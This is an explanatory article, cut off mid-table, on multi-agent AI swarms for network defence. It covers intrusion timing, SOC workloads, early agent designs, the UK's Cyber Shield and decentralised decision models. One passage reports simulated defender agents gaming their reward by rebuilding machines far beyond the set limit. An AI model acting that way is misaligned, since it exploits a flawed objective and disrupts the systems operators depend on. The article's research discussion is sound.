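# Agent swarms for cyber defence and the risks of automated conflict at machine speed

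## What is a defensive agent swarm, and why does speed matter?

A defensive agent swarm consists of many software agents that share information and divide the work of protecting a computer network, with or without a central coordinator. Each agent pursues a goal by observing, deciding and acting over many steps with little human direction. Many newer agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and have tools to search records, query machines and change settings. Specialists use "red agents" for those that attack a system to find its weaknesses and "blue agents" for those that detect and contain attacks and repair the damage.

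*Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a short post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists three jobs AI could do for defenders: hardening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating intrusions, and responding to them. Governments, including the UK's, have taken up the idea. *Cyber Shield* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the UK programme.

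The main argument for handing this work to software is that intruders can move through a network faster than people can read the alerts about them. How strong that argument is depends on what happens during an intrusion and how long attackers and defenders each take to act.

### An intrusion, step by step

A hospital might have two thousand computers, a gateway that lets staff log in from home, a server that stores patient records, a directory server that holds every account, and a set of backups.

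The intruder first has to get in, perhaps through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. A program or procedure that uses the flaw is called an exploit. If the gateway has a vulnerability, its maker can remove it with a patch, a change to the software. The hospital still has to install the patch, which may mean taking the gateway down on a night when the on-call radiologist needs it. A vulnerability that attackers can use before the maker has a fix is called a zero-day.

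Many intruders get in without exploiting a software flaw. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, reports that 32% of intrusions began with exploits and 11% with persuasive phone calls. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) attributes 43.9% of incidents to working passwords on accounts with no second login check, and 24.6% to exploits. The two firms have different clients, so their figures differ, and neither set covers all intrusions. The hospital might notice a login from an unfamiliar country, or a program running on the gateway that never ran there before. It might also notice nothing, because gateways and routers typically lack the monitoring software that ordinary computers carry (Kutscher, 2026).

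The gateway itself holds little worth stealing, so the intruder looks for credentials, such as passwords or the tokens that keep a user logged in. An intruder using a technician's credentials appears in the records as that technician. Only context can reveal the intrusion, such as the fact that this technician has never before opened the billing server at 3 a.m. The hospital can disable the account in seconds, but if it picks the wrong account, a doctor on the night shift loses access to prescriptions. How much the intruder can reach with a stolen account depends on how much that account could already open. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) quotes Microsoft blaming an old problem, "too much standing access, too loosely enforced".

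The intruder then spreads from the first compromised machine to others, which is called lateral movement. The intruder moves from the gateway to the technician's workstation, and from there to the directory server. Whoever controls that server can create accounts at will. A defender may notice data passing between two machines that have never communicated before, and can respond with containment, which means cutting off a machine, account or connection so that the intrusion cannot spread. Before the intruder leaves the gateway, containment only requires unplugging that one device. An hour later it may require taking down the directory server, which would block every login in the building while there are patients on the wards.

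The last step is theft or sabotage. Defenders can see an unusual volume of outgoing data when the attacker copies out patient records, or thousands of files changing at once when it encrypts the hospital's files for ransom. By then their options are poor. They can block outgoing traffic, switch machines off or restore from backup. Kutscher describes ransomware groups in 2025 targeting the backups too, which leaves the victim to pay the ransom or rebuild its systems.

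### How long the defender has

Breakout time is the interval between an intruder's first entry and first lateral movement, while the intrusion is still easy to contain. CrowdStrike, an American security software company, introduced the measure in 2018. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, and 27 seconds for the fastest. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the average was 1 hour 58 minutes in the 2018 edition and 48 minutes in the 2025 edition.

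CrowdStrike's figures come from threat hunting across its own customers, so they miss organisations that use another vendor or none. The newest average covers criminals but not spies. The averages also exclude intruders whom defenders stop on the first machine, because those intruders never break out. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in the result too, since it sells protection against fast intruders. A fourfold fall is hard to attribute to these problems, but the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the exact times. Rival firms, which also sell security, report the same direction. Columbus cites investigators at Palo Alto Networks, whose fastest cases went from entry to stolen data in 72 minutes, four times faster than a year earlier.

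In September 2026 CrowdStrike's executives declared the measure obsolete, with its president saying, "There's no gap left to measure." One reason is that the company had begun to catch AI agents running intrusions at about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a person. But defenders had a speed problem before agents arrived. The average had already dropped to 48 minutes by 2024, and the company's chief executive now describes even the 27-second case as human speed with better tools.

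Some intruders are also in no hurry. Kutscher reports that the median dwell time, the period an intruder spends inside a network before anyone notices, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. In espionage cases, the median was 122 days. A response that takes seconds doesn't help against a patient spy until someone detects the intrusion.

### Where a security team's time goes

Analysts in a security operations centre, or SOC, watch for intrusions. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how a SOC usually works. A central system collects records from machines and network equipment and raises an alert when something matches a detection rule. Tier 1 analysts sort the alerts, tier 2 analysts investigate the ones that look serious, and tier 3 analysts hunt for intruders the rules missed and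 reconstruct what they did.

Almost none of the alerts are linked to true attacks. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied four years of logs from a working SOC, containing 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022. Analysts there faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts were linked to a true attack, and another 27% recorded attempts that failed. The largest group, 49%, were benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate business reason. Benign triggers are one type of false positive (an alarm raised by harmless activity), and no one can dismiss them without knowing the local circumstances.

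Even a very accurate filter sends analysts mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose 100,000 alerts arrive in a day and 10 belong to real attacks, the proportion that Yang and colleagues found. A filter that keeps 99% of the real alerts and wrongly keeps 1% of the rest will forward about 10 real alerts and 1,000 false ones, so about 99% of what analysts receive is still false. Ndichu and colleagues call this base-rate problem a primary driver of alert fatigue, in which tired analysts start skimming alerts or silencing whole categories.

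Analysts then have to investigate the alerts. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automating attack investigation, estimates that a person takes 10 to 20 minutes to handle one high-severity alert, in an organisation where hundreds a day remain after filtering. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts would take 75 hours, or more than nine eight-hour shifts. Kohgadai (2026), who directs product marketing at a company that sells AI for SOCs, reports longer times in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a survey of 250 security staff and managers. An alert waits 55 minutes on average before an analyst picks it up, a thorough investigation takes another 75, and 28% of alerts are never investigated. Independent figures would be useful, but *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in SOCs, notes that there is no standard way to measure analysts' effort. It relies instead on practitioners' experience and assumes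 that 20% of the effort on an alert goes to triage, 50% to analysis and 30% to writing it up.

Going by the averages, the intruder has left the first machine before anyone opens the alert. The medians in Kohgadai's survey are lower, at 23 minutes of waiting and about 45 of investigation, but the analyst still starts investigating only six minutes before the intruder moves on. This assumes the alert fires at the moment of entry, which favours the defender. The comparison is also rough because it combines figures from two vendors with different customers.

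In one real case, most of the delay came after detection, while people worked out what to do and did it. In September 2026 attackers broke into the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run non-profit. The institute published its timings, which Columbus reports. Detection took 19 minutes, the first response took 19 hours, and containment took another nine. A commercial SOC would surely have been faster, since the volunteers had to assemble in person, but a better detector would have saved them only 19 minutes out of more than a day.

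### From disclosure to exploitation

Defenders have to patch quickly once a maker discloses a flaw, because the disclosure also shows attackers where to look. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the latest figures from Rapid7, another security vendor. In the third quarter of 2026, exploitation began an average of three days after public disclosure, and 71% of it began within a week. The company tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity. Rapid7 bases its quarterly reports on its own research and on the customers it monitors (*Nearly Two-Thirds of Vulnerabilities Exploited in Q2 2026 Required No User Interaction*, 2026), and it sells help with this problem.

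The three-day figure covers only flaws that were later exploited, which Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* puts at 0.8% of disclosures in 2025. So the hospital only has to patch those few within three days, but it must guess which ones they are.

Other published figures look wildly different because they time different things.

- Google's threat researchers start the clock at the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives their series: an average of 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025. A negative average is possible because attackers use zero-days before any patch exists.
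- Rapid7's figure for 2025 stops the clock when the US government adds a flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. By that measure the median was five days and the mean 28.5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026).
- Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* times disclosure to first observed exploitation, as Rapid7 now does, yet arrives at an average of 745 days for 2020. A few old flaws that attackers first picked up years later would be enough to produce a number like that.
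- CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) starts when someone publishes working exploit code. Of the exploitation it observed for such flaws in the first half of 2026, 88% came within 48 hours.

Google's and Rapid7's series each fall over time, which is decent evidence that the window is shrinking, but the figures here can't be combined into a single trend.

AI has played a limited part in this so far. CrowdStrike says the pattern began before the most capable models, but expects them to speed it up. Pogorelec notes that Rapid7 found AI playing an operational role in 8% of the threat reports it tracked, and that people still chose the targets. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that British officials have seen AI drive a surge in the discovery of flaws. They have not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation,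 but expect one within months. NCSC New Zealand already tells organisations to assume that intruders will get in. If that is right, more of the burden shifts from patching to detection and containment.

### Fixed automation, agents and swarms

SOCs have automated parts of their work for years. A rule that blocks an internet address after fifty failed logins acts instantly, but it would not stop the intruder in the hospital, who logged in with the right password on the first try. Longer scripts can chain several steps, but only steps chosen in advance. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) sets fixed procedures apart because, although they may weigh a good deal of evidence, they do not decide what further evidence to fetch when the first batch is inconclusive.

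An agent with tools decides what to do next based on what it has found so far. Given an alert about the technician's account, it might search the login records, find that the session came through the gateway, search the gateway's records for that hour, and either propose disabling the account or disable it itself.

Defenders use several agents partly because two thousand computers produce more activity than one agent can follow, and partly because an agent checks its own work badly. When Tsegai and colleagues had a single agent review its own verdicts on alerts, it corrected 16 wrong ones but changed 79 right ones to wrong. Their alternative divides the job among four agents. One plans the investigation and commits to a verdict, a second runs the searches, a third challenges the verdict from a separate context, and a fourth rules on the dispute or sends the case back for more evidence. *CORTEX*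 (2025) likewise splits alert triage among agents that mirror the roles of human analysts. Four agents working on one alert are a very small swarm, but they divide work and share findings as a larger one would.

The judge makes that design centrally coordinated. At the scale of the hospital, a central coordinator would receive every agent's findings and issue every order. It would see the whole network, but an intruder who disabled or captured it would defeat the whole defence. A decentralised swarm has no central coordinator. The agent on each machine exchanges warnings with its neighbours, and they act when enough of them agree, for instance by cutting off a workstation once three neighbours have reported it. The swarm can survive the loss of any one agent, but each agent acts on a partial view, so two parts of the network may reach opposite conclusions about the same server.

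Either kind could work at machine speed, acting within seconds or minutes, too fast for a person to review each step. Some SOCs already allow this, but only for less risky actions. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which has commercial sponsors, found that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine learning but only 36% have built it into a defined workflow. In Kohgadai's survey, 57% of respondents let AI read or recommend but leave every action to a person. Another 30% let it carry out low-risk actions by itself, 13% also allow medium-risk ones, and none give it full autonomy. A swarm that must wait for approval can act only as fast as the person approving, so arguing for swarms on the basis of speed means arguing for removing human approval.

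One central question is whether such agents can defend a network well enough that a hospital would let them cut off a server at three in the morning with nobody watching. The other is what happens when attackers run agents too, and each side's software reacts to the other's faster than anyone can follow.

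## Who has proposed defending networks with many agents?

Researchers have proposed defending computers with many small cooperating programs since the 1990s. In most early designs, the programs watched and reported, and people decided what to do. Later proposals, from a NATO research group and the UK government, would let agents change working systems themselves.

### Computer immune systems

In the 1990s Stephanie Forrest, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, and colleagues modelled a computer defence on the immune system. The body makes immune cells with random receptors, destroys those that react to its own tissue and releases the rest. Whatever a surviving cell binds to is therefore probably foreign, so the body doesn't need a list of every germ.

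*Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) describes a procedure called negative selection. The software records normal data, the "self", as a set of short strings. It then generates random strings, discards any that match the self and keeps the rest as detectors. If a detector later matches a string in the data, the data has changed.

Suppose a random detector matches a random string 1% of the time, and treat the matches as independent. With N detectors, the chance of missing a given foreign string is 0.99^N, so about 230 detectors bring it down to 10%. Each machine can carry its own set, so one machine may detect an intruder that another misses. But the number of candidates needed to produce these detectors grows rapidly with the number of self strings. A random candidate is kept only if it matches none of the S self strings, which has probability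 0.99^S. Getting 230 detectors therefore takes about 630 candidates if the self has 100 strings, and about 5.3 million if it has 1,000. Stricter matching lets more candidates survive, but each detector then covers less, so the software needs more of them. Kim and Bentley (2001) ran into this scaling problem when they tried negative selection on real network traffic.

Hofmeyr and Forrest (2000), in *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System*, applied the idea of an immune system to connections among 50 computers at a university. Each computer had its own detectors. When a detector raised an alarm, the system deleted that detector unless an operator confirmed the alarm within a limited time. This removes false positives over time, provided that someone reads the alarms.

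In *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, Somayaji and Forrest (2000) described an extension to the Linux operating system that could act on the anomalies it detected. It learned the short sequences of requests that each program normally makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. When a program departed from its usual sequences, the extension slowed it down, and the delay grew exponentially with the number of recent anomalies. A single odd request caused almost no delay, while a sustained attack would stall until the connection timed out. Nobody had to approve the response, but it affected only one program on one machine, and a mistake usually slowed the program rather than stopping it.

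The idea spread more widely than the software. Hofmeyr founded a company, Sana Security, to sell behaviour-based protection, and the antivirus maker AVG bought it in 2009. Many security products now look for unusual behaviour, though they also draw on other earlier work. Besides the effort of making detectors, the approach had another weakness. Wagner and Soto (2002) showed that attackers who knew how it worked could disguise an intrusion as a normal sequence of requests.

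### Purdue's agents and the digital ants

*An Architecture for Intrusion Detection using Autonomous Agents* (Balasubramaniyan, Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues, 1998) proposed dividing intrusion detection among many small agents, each watching one thing on one machine. Most intrusion detectors of the time sent everything to one central program, which could fail, fall behind or need a restart whenever someone changed its rules. In the proposed system, Purdue University's Autonomous Agents for Intrusion Detection (AAFID), an agent might count failed logins over five minutes. Each machine's agents report to a "transceiver", which starts and stops them and condenses their reports. Transceivers report to "monitors", which can spot a pattern across several machines, such as one account failing to log in to twenty of them.

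AAFID's agents did not communicate directly with each other and could not raise an alarm themselves. Only the transceivers and monitors could do that. The Purdue group acknowledged that the monitors partly reintroduced the problem of a single point of failure, because losing one meant the system could not detect anything that only that monitor was correlating.

The group built prototypes, the later one in Perl, which made agents quick to write but resource-intensive to run. AAFID remained a research system, but today's commercial tools also put a small program on each machine and send its reports to a server. Companies probably kept this part of the design because it is easy to manage. A customer knows which program is on which machine and can switch it off.

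Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and Wake Forest University gave up some of that predictability with their "digital ants". *Ant-Based Cyber Security* (Haack, Fink and colleagues, 2011) describes mobile agents that wander from machine to machine, each carrying one simple test. A program on each machine, called the sentinel, judges whether an ant's finding helps to explain a problem. If it does, the sentinel rewards the ant, which then leaves a digital scent trail as it moves on. Other ants follow the trail to the suspicious machine and run their own tests. The trail fades if they find nothing more.

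"Sergeants" ranked above the sentinels, and each was responsible for a group of machines. A human supervisor ranked above the sergeants, set policy and kept ultimate control. Ants could run only on machines that had a sentinel. In a 2009 trial at Wake Forest, Errin Fulp's group released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, into a network of 64 machines, and the ants found it. The researchers later looked at protecting power grids the same way.

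A successful hunt on 64 machines is weak evidence that the design would work in a hospital with two thousand, let alone one with ordinary false positives. The design also requires administrators to let code roam the network and run on every machine, as a worm does. It is hard to persuade them to allow this, and that may be a better explanation for why the ants stayed in the laboratory than any flaw in how they searched.

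### NATO's agents for the battlefield

A NATO research group that worked from 2016 to 2019 wanted agents to have much more authority. Its members included Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory and Paul Théron of the French defence company Thales. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) sets out a template for others to build from.

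They had in mind a military vehicle or drone with enemy software already on board. Its radio link may be weak or jammed, and nobody nearby knows how to remove an intruder. A defensive agent there cannot send its findings to a central server and wait. The template therefore gives the agent five functions:

- sensing, which builds a picture of the machine's state
- planning, which predicts where that state is heading and selects a response
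- collaboration with other agents, or with people when it can reach them
- action, including a check that the action worked
- learning from the result

The agent also has to hide, because enemy software would try to find and destroy it.

Such an agent could delete or quarantine software without human approval. Kott and colleagues restricted destructive actions to the computer the agent runs on and put them under rules of engagement that people write in advance. They accepted that the agent might break a friendly machine or destroy useful data, and argued that commanders must weigh this risk against what the enemy would do if the agent did not act. This argument is reasonable for a drone under attack, but much weaker for a hospital, where the agent can usually contact a person first.

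For years this work produced mostly documents. An international working group continued after the NATO project and published a book in 2023 and an early open-source prototype. The template required an agent that could plan against an unfamiliar intruder, and in 2019 there was no good way to build one. Language models have since made that kind of planning more plausible. The template also restricted the agent to a single computer, which would limit the damage from a bad decision, but the UK's plan needs agents to work together across organisations.

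### The UK's Cyber Shield

Dan Jarvis, the UK's security minister, announced plans for a "national cyber shield" in April 2026. On 27 May Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, confirmed in the agency's first annual lecture that it had a blueprint for the shield. According to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*, the government wants the system to be running within five years and to cover energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services.

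The NCSC published an outline on 7 July. It reasoned that AI has cut some of an attacker's preparation from weeks to minutes, and that the threat will grow worse. SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) notes that the agency had not yet seen an attack on real systems that was autonomous from start to finish, but expected such attacks and wanted to prepare before they arrived.

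The plan centres on pairing red and blue agents. At the hospital, a red agent might probe the staff gateway and find a flaw. A blue agent would then watch for anyone using it, contain any intruder who did, and eventually repair the flaw. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*, a close summary of the NCSC's text, describes the agents first identifying vulnerabilities and threats, and only later moving on to automated repair.

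The NCSC lists six capabilities that the system would need. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* (2026) and ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* describe them in similar terms:

- Reliable and explainable AI, which system owners trust enough to let it make significant changes to working systems in real time.
- Federated agents, which belong to separate organisations but can identify, trust and communicate with one another.
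- Vulnerability discovery and mitigation at a scale that human teams could not manage.
- Coordinated detection and response, so that a warning from one organisation helps the others to find and contain the same intruder.
- National-level scanning of important UK internet addresses for exposed weaknesses, with analysis of the pooled results.
- National-level mitigation, such as automatically blocking domains and networks known to be malicious.

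The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC admits that some functions need significant progress in research. The gap makes sense because a repair, unlike a careful scan, changes the system, and a bad repair to a hospital's gateway can lock out the radiologist.

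#### Who would control the agents

Most accounts of the July plan put the agents under the control of the organisations that own the systems. A hospital, for example, would decide whether an agent may disable an account, and the NCSC could not disable the account directly. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a looser arrangement, in which agents could run national operations either on behalf of the UK or under the authority of individual organisations, within limits set by owners, government bodies or regulators.

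The difference matters most in an emergency. Suppose the NCSC wants every hospital to cut its connections to a software supplier that attackers have taken over. If the decision rests with owners, some hospitals will refuse or be slow to answer, leaving the attackers a way in. But if the government can order the disconnection, one mistaken order disconnects every hospital at once. The October funding announcement did not settle this. Stan (2026) points out in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* that the announcement omits when the tools will be deployed and how far they may act without human oversight.

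#### What the autumn of 2026 added

In October, HM Treasury announced £60 million for Cyber Shield in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and security firms, as well as money for planning a regulatory sandbox, where organisations could try out agents under supervision. A further £70 million sets up the National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, or NERV Centre, which will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

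The NCSC's annual review followed in November, and Martin reports that it divides the work more clearly. The NCSC will provide a platform and threat intelligence, while security companies and open-source developers build the agents that run inside organisations. Jarvis had said in April that the country could not protect itself "simply by purchasing off-the-shelf vendor solutions", but vendors will still make many of the agents, though these may not be off-the-shelf products.

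The order of work also seems to have changed. In July, finding flaws came first, but according to the review, the first phase of Cyber Shield will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks. The NCSC now describes the programme as one for "agentic detection, analysis and response". Much of the search for flaws has moved to the NERV Centre and to Project DROMOS, in which the government uses advanced AI to look for weaknesses in its own networks. DROMOS began as a four-week pilot and then expanded to live government systems. Martin reports that it found hundreds of potential security issues there, some of them critical.

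By the end of 2026 the government was running AI that finds flaws, had funded agents that would block attacks, and had given no date for agents that repair systems by themselves. This cautious order is probably the right one, but it leaves the country exposed for a while. According to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), the agency thinks it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028, which is three years before the five years from Keast-Butler's lecture end in 2031.

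#### Doubts about delivery

The NCSC says the plan "faces significant delivery challenges" and that government cannot build or run the system alone. Practitioners agree, although most of those quoted in the trade press work for security companies with their own products to sell.

Old systems are one obstacle. Michael Adjei of Illumio, which sells tools for containing intrusions, told Computer Weekly that most of the organisations behind national resilience have ageing infrastructure and slow patching schedules, so their defences won't run at machine speed in practice. If a scanner at the hospital runs on software that its maker abandoned years ago, an agent has no patch to install. Adjei also doubted that public bodies could keep paying for AI at this scale. The £60 million covers only the first phase, and nobody has published what an organisation would pay to run its agents.

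Michael Jepson, who heads penetration testing at the security firm CybaVerse, argues that attackers mostly breach organisations through ordinary failures, such as weak passwords, poorly enforced login checks and misconfigured settings. Many organisations also cannot see much of their own network. An agent can't defend a server that appears in no inventory and sends it no records. In SecurityWeek, Jepson puts tracking machines, access control, patching and monitoring ahead of sophisticated AI.

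The annual review's figures partly support Jepson. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: exploiting applications that face the internet, phishing (tricking staff with fake messages), misusing valid accounts, or exploiting remote services. But detection agents are meant to catch familiar methods. The intruder in the hospital used a technician's real account, and an agent watching logins has a fair chance of noticing that at 3 a.m. Jepson's objection is stronger against agents that repair software, since patching doesn't stop an intruder who has a stolen password.

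The government seems to accept much of this. On the same day as the July plan, it launched a voluntary pledge on basic security with 60 founding signatories. In its National Cyber Action Plan, published on 9 December, it calls basic security measures the most important step the country can take and acknowledges that many organisations have not taken them, according to Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan*. The plan allocates £2.5 billion over four years to offensive cyber operations, and £194 million to defence and the growth of the security industry, including £60 million for Cyber Shield, according to The News International's *UK bets £2.5 billion on a major offensive cyber warfare push* (2026).

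Pete Luban of AttackIQ, which sells security testing, thinks the biggest challenge will be getting government, infrastructure operators and private companies to share intelligence that others can trust and act on. A hospital that reports an intrusion quickly also reveals its weaknesses. If its agents act on a warning from a water company, the hospital is relying on the water company's security as well as its own.

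Someone also has to act on what the agents find. Kevin Marriott of Immersive, a cyber training company, asks whether the results of large-scale scanning will lead to repairs or "simply disappear into the abyss". Stan reports that the AI minister said AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector. The number of those flaws that have been fixed would be more useful, but neither Stan nor Martin reports it.

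Dave Chismon of the NCSC gives a more general reason to expect slow progress in *One does not simply defend agentically*, arguing that defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers can. He quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker needs a working exploit, but a defender who already has the patch for the hospital's gateway still needs a manager to approve the interruption and someone to take responsibility if it goes wrong, and a faster agent hardly helps with either.

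### Programmes in other countries

The United States has funded many of the components that a multi-agent defence would need. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which seven autonomous systems attacked one another's software and patched their own. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, held from 2023 to 2025, asked teams to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software, and the finalists agreed to release their code. CASTLE, a DARPA programme begun in 2022, trains defensive agents by trial and error in simulated networks. None of these research programmes put agents in charge of defending a national network.

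DARPA has also considered giving agents far more authority than Cyber Shield would. In 2017 it launched Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS) to develop agents for use against botnets, which are large groups of hijacked machines under one controller. The agents would enter infected networks through known vulnerabilities and disable the hostile software there. Those networks belong to third parties, so the agents would be breaking into other people's computers to clean them. By most accounts, the UK's plan keeps each agent within systems whose owner has agreed to have it.

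In 2023 the European Commission proposed a "European Cyber Shield", which had nearly the same name as the UK's programme but a quite different function. Lawmakers renamed it the European Cybersecurity Alert System, and the law creating it, the Cyber Solidarity Act, came into force in February 2025. The system links national and cross-border centres that pool data, use AI to help detect threats and warn one another. The centres have no agents that can isolate a machine inside a hospital. AIDA (Artificial Intelligence Deployable Agent), a research project that receives money from the European Defence Fund, is closer to the NATO template because it aims to put defensive agents into military systems.

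Israel announced a "Cyber Dome" in 2022 that would use AI to help detect and respond to attacks across the country. Like Cyber Shield, it is national in scale, but officials described a central effort to combine data and coordinate the response, and said little about autonomous agents inside each organisation.

Public sources on China describe more commercial products than government plans. Large security companies, including Qi An Xin and 360, have offered language-model tools for security teams since 2023. It is much harder to find out what the Chinese state runs on its own networks, as it is with most governments. Governments have good reasons to announce that they are building cyber defences, but equally good reasons not to disclose which parts work.

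## How do many agents watch a network and agree on a response?

Each agent in a swarm sees only part of the network, but the swarm has to reach a single decision, such as whether to disable a technician's account. The agents repeat a cycle in which they observe the network, share what they found, pool the evidence, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked.

### One turn of the cycle

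Suppose an intruder has entered the hospital's network with a technician's password. The agent on the gateway detects a login from an unfamiliar country, and the agent on the billing server detects the technician's account accessing that server at 3 a.m. Both events could be innocent, and both agents may have missed others. *Learning Communication Between Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains defenders in a simulated network where automatic monitoring detects only half of all exploits.

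The agents then share what they saw. They can send summaries instead of full records, which would be slow to send and would spread patient data around the building. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) fit a warning into eight bits. Five bits mark which of the five agents' areas the suspicious activity came from, two give the level of compromise, and one shows whether the sender is busy. In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025), agents that sent one-bit messages outperformed agents that needed to know the state of the whole network. But the one-bit agents worked out the bit's meaning during training, so a person or an outside agent couldn't easily read it.

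The swarm can pool evidence by multiplying odds. Suppose one session in 10,000 is an intrusion, a foreign login is 20 times more common in intrusions than in honest sessions, and a 3 a.m. visit to the billing server is 30 times more common. Together, these clues raise the odds to 600 in 10,000, a probability of about 6%. The agent on the technician's workstation then reports that the technician is working there at the same moment. If that is 50 times more common in intrusions, the odds become 3 to 1. No single agent could have reached that figure. But the multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent, and a technician who gets an urgent call about the billing server while on holiday abroad would produce the first two together.

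The choice of response depends on the possible harm as well as the odds. At 3 to 1, disabling one account for an hour is sensible, because the hospital can easily reverse it. Taking down the directory server needs much stronger evidence. The agents also have to avoid interfering with each other, for instance by wiping a machine while another agent is still copying evidence from it.

Finally, an agent checks whether the response worked. Disabling an account may not end sessions that are already open, so the intruder could still be in the billing server. If the agent finds an open session, it treats this as a new observation and the cycle starts again.

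### The decision problem

Researchers model this as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the agents' actions. "Partially observable" means that agents do not see that state directly, and "decentralised" means that each one acts on its own information. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) writes the model as ⟨I, S, A, T, R, Ω, O⟩:

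- I is the set of agents.
- S is the set of possible states. A state includes the true condition of every machine and account, and where the intruder is.
- A contains the actions open to each agent, such as searching a log, disabling an account or doing nothing.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and what all the agents do.
- R is the reward that the agents share. It might subtract points for a stolen patient record, and also for a ward that cannot log in.
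- Ω contains the observations each agent could receive.
- O gives the probability of each combination of observations, and so covers missed intrusions and false positives.

Each agent follows a policy, a rule that picks its next action from the history of its own observations. The problem is to find the set of policies, one per agent, with the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps h:

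maximise E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁)]

Here sₜ is the state at step t and aₜ is the combination of all the agents' actions. Sending a message counts as an action, and receiving one counts as an observation.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is far harder than planning for one agent. With two or more agents, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Even an agent that chooses between two actions at each of five steps, and receives one of two observations after each, has 2³¹ possible policies, or about two billion. Two such agents have 2⁶² combinations of policies, and neither can work out its best policy without knowing the other's.

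Nobody solves this problem exactly for a real network. Agents instead learn workable policies by trial and error in simulation. In one common method, a central critic receives every agent's observations during training and scores their choices. The designers then remove the critic, and each agent acts on its own observations. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) applies the model to CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated network that researchers use to compare defenders. Each of the five agents receives 210 values, nearly all of them yes-or-no, and picks from up to 242 actions.

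The reward is easy to get wrong. Silva allowed 50 machine rebuilds per trial, but agents trained on the reward alone averaged between 311 and 430. Rebuilding a machine removes an intruder but also takes the machine offline, and the reward did not penalise this enough. Silva therefore trains the agents to respect explicit limits on rebuilds, on rebuilds without visible evidence and on firewall changes.

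T is also a weakness because it models the attacker as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. A real intruder who notices that the swarm always disables accounts first can steal several, so that losing one doesn't cut off access.

### Central monitor, hierarchy or peers

The NATO group's template, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018), allows several ways to organise the agents. A master agent may command simple clients, or the agents may negotiate as equals. An intermediate option is a hierarchy in which local coordinators report to a higher one.

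The table compares the three designs for the hospital's 2,000 machines, with one agent on each. The hierarchy has 40 groups of 50 machines, and each peer talks to 10 neighbours. The message counts are simple arithmetic for one round of reports.

| | Central monitor | Hierarchy | Peer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | One hop to the monitor, but reports may queue there | One hop for local decisions, two for network-wide ones | One hop between neighbours, at least four to reach everyone |
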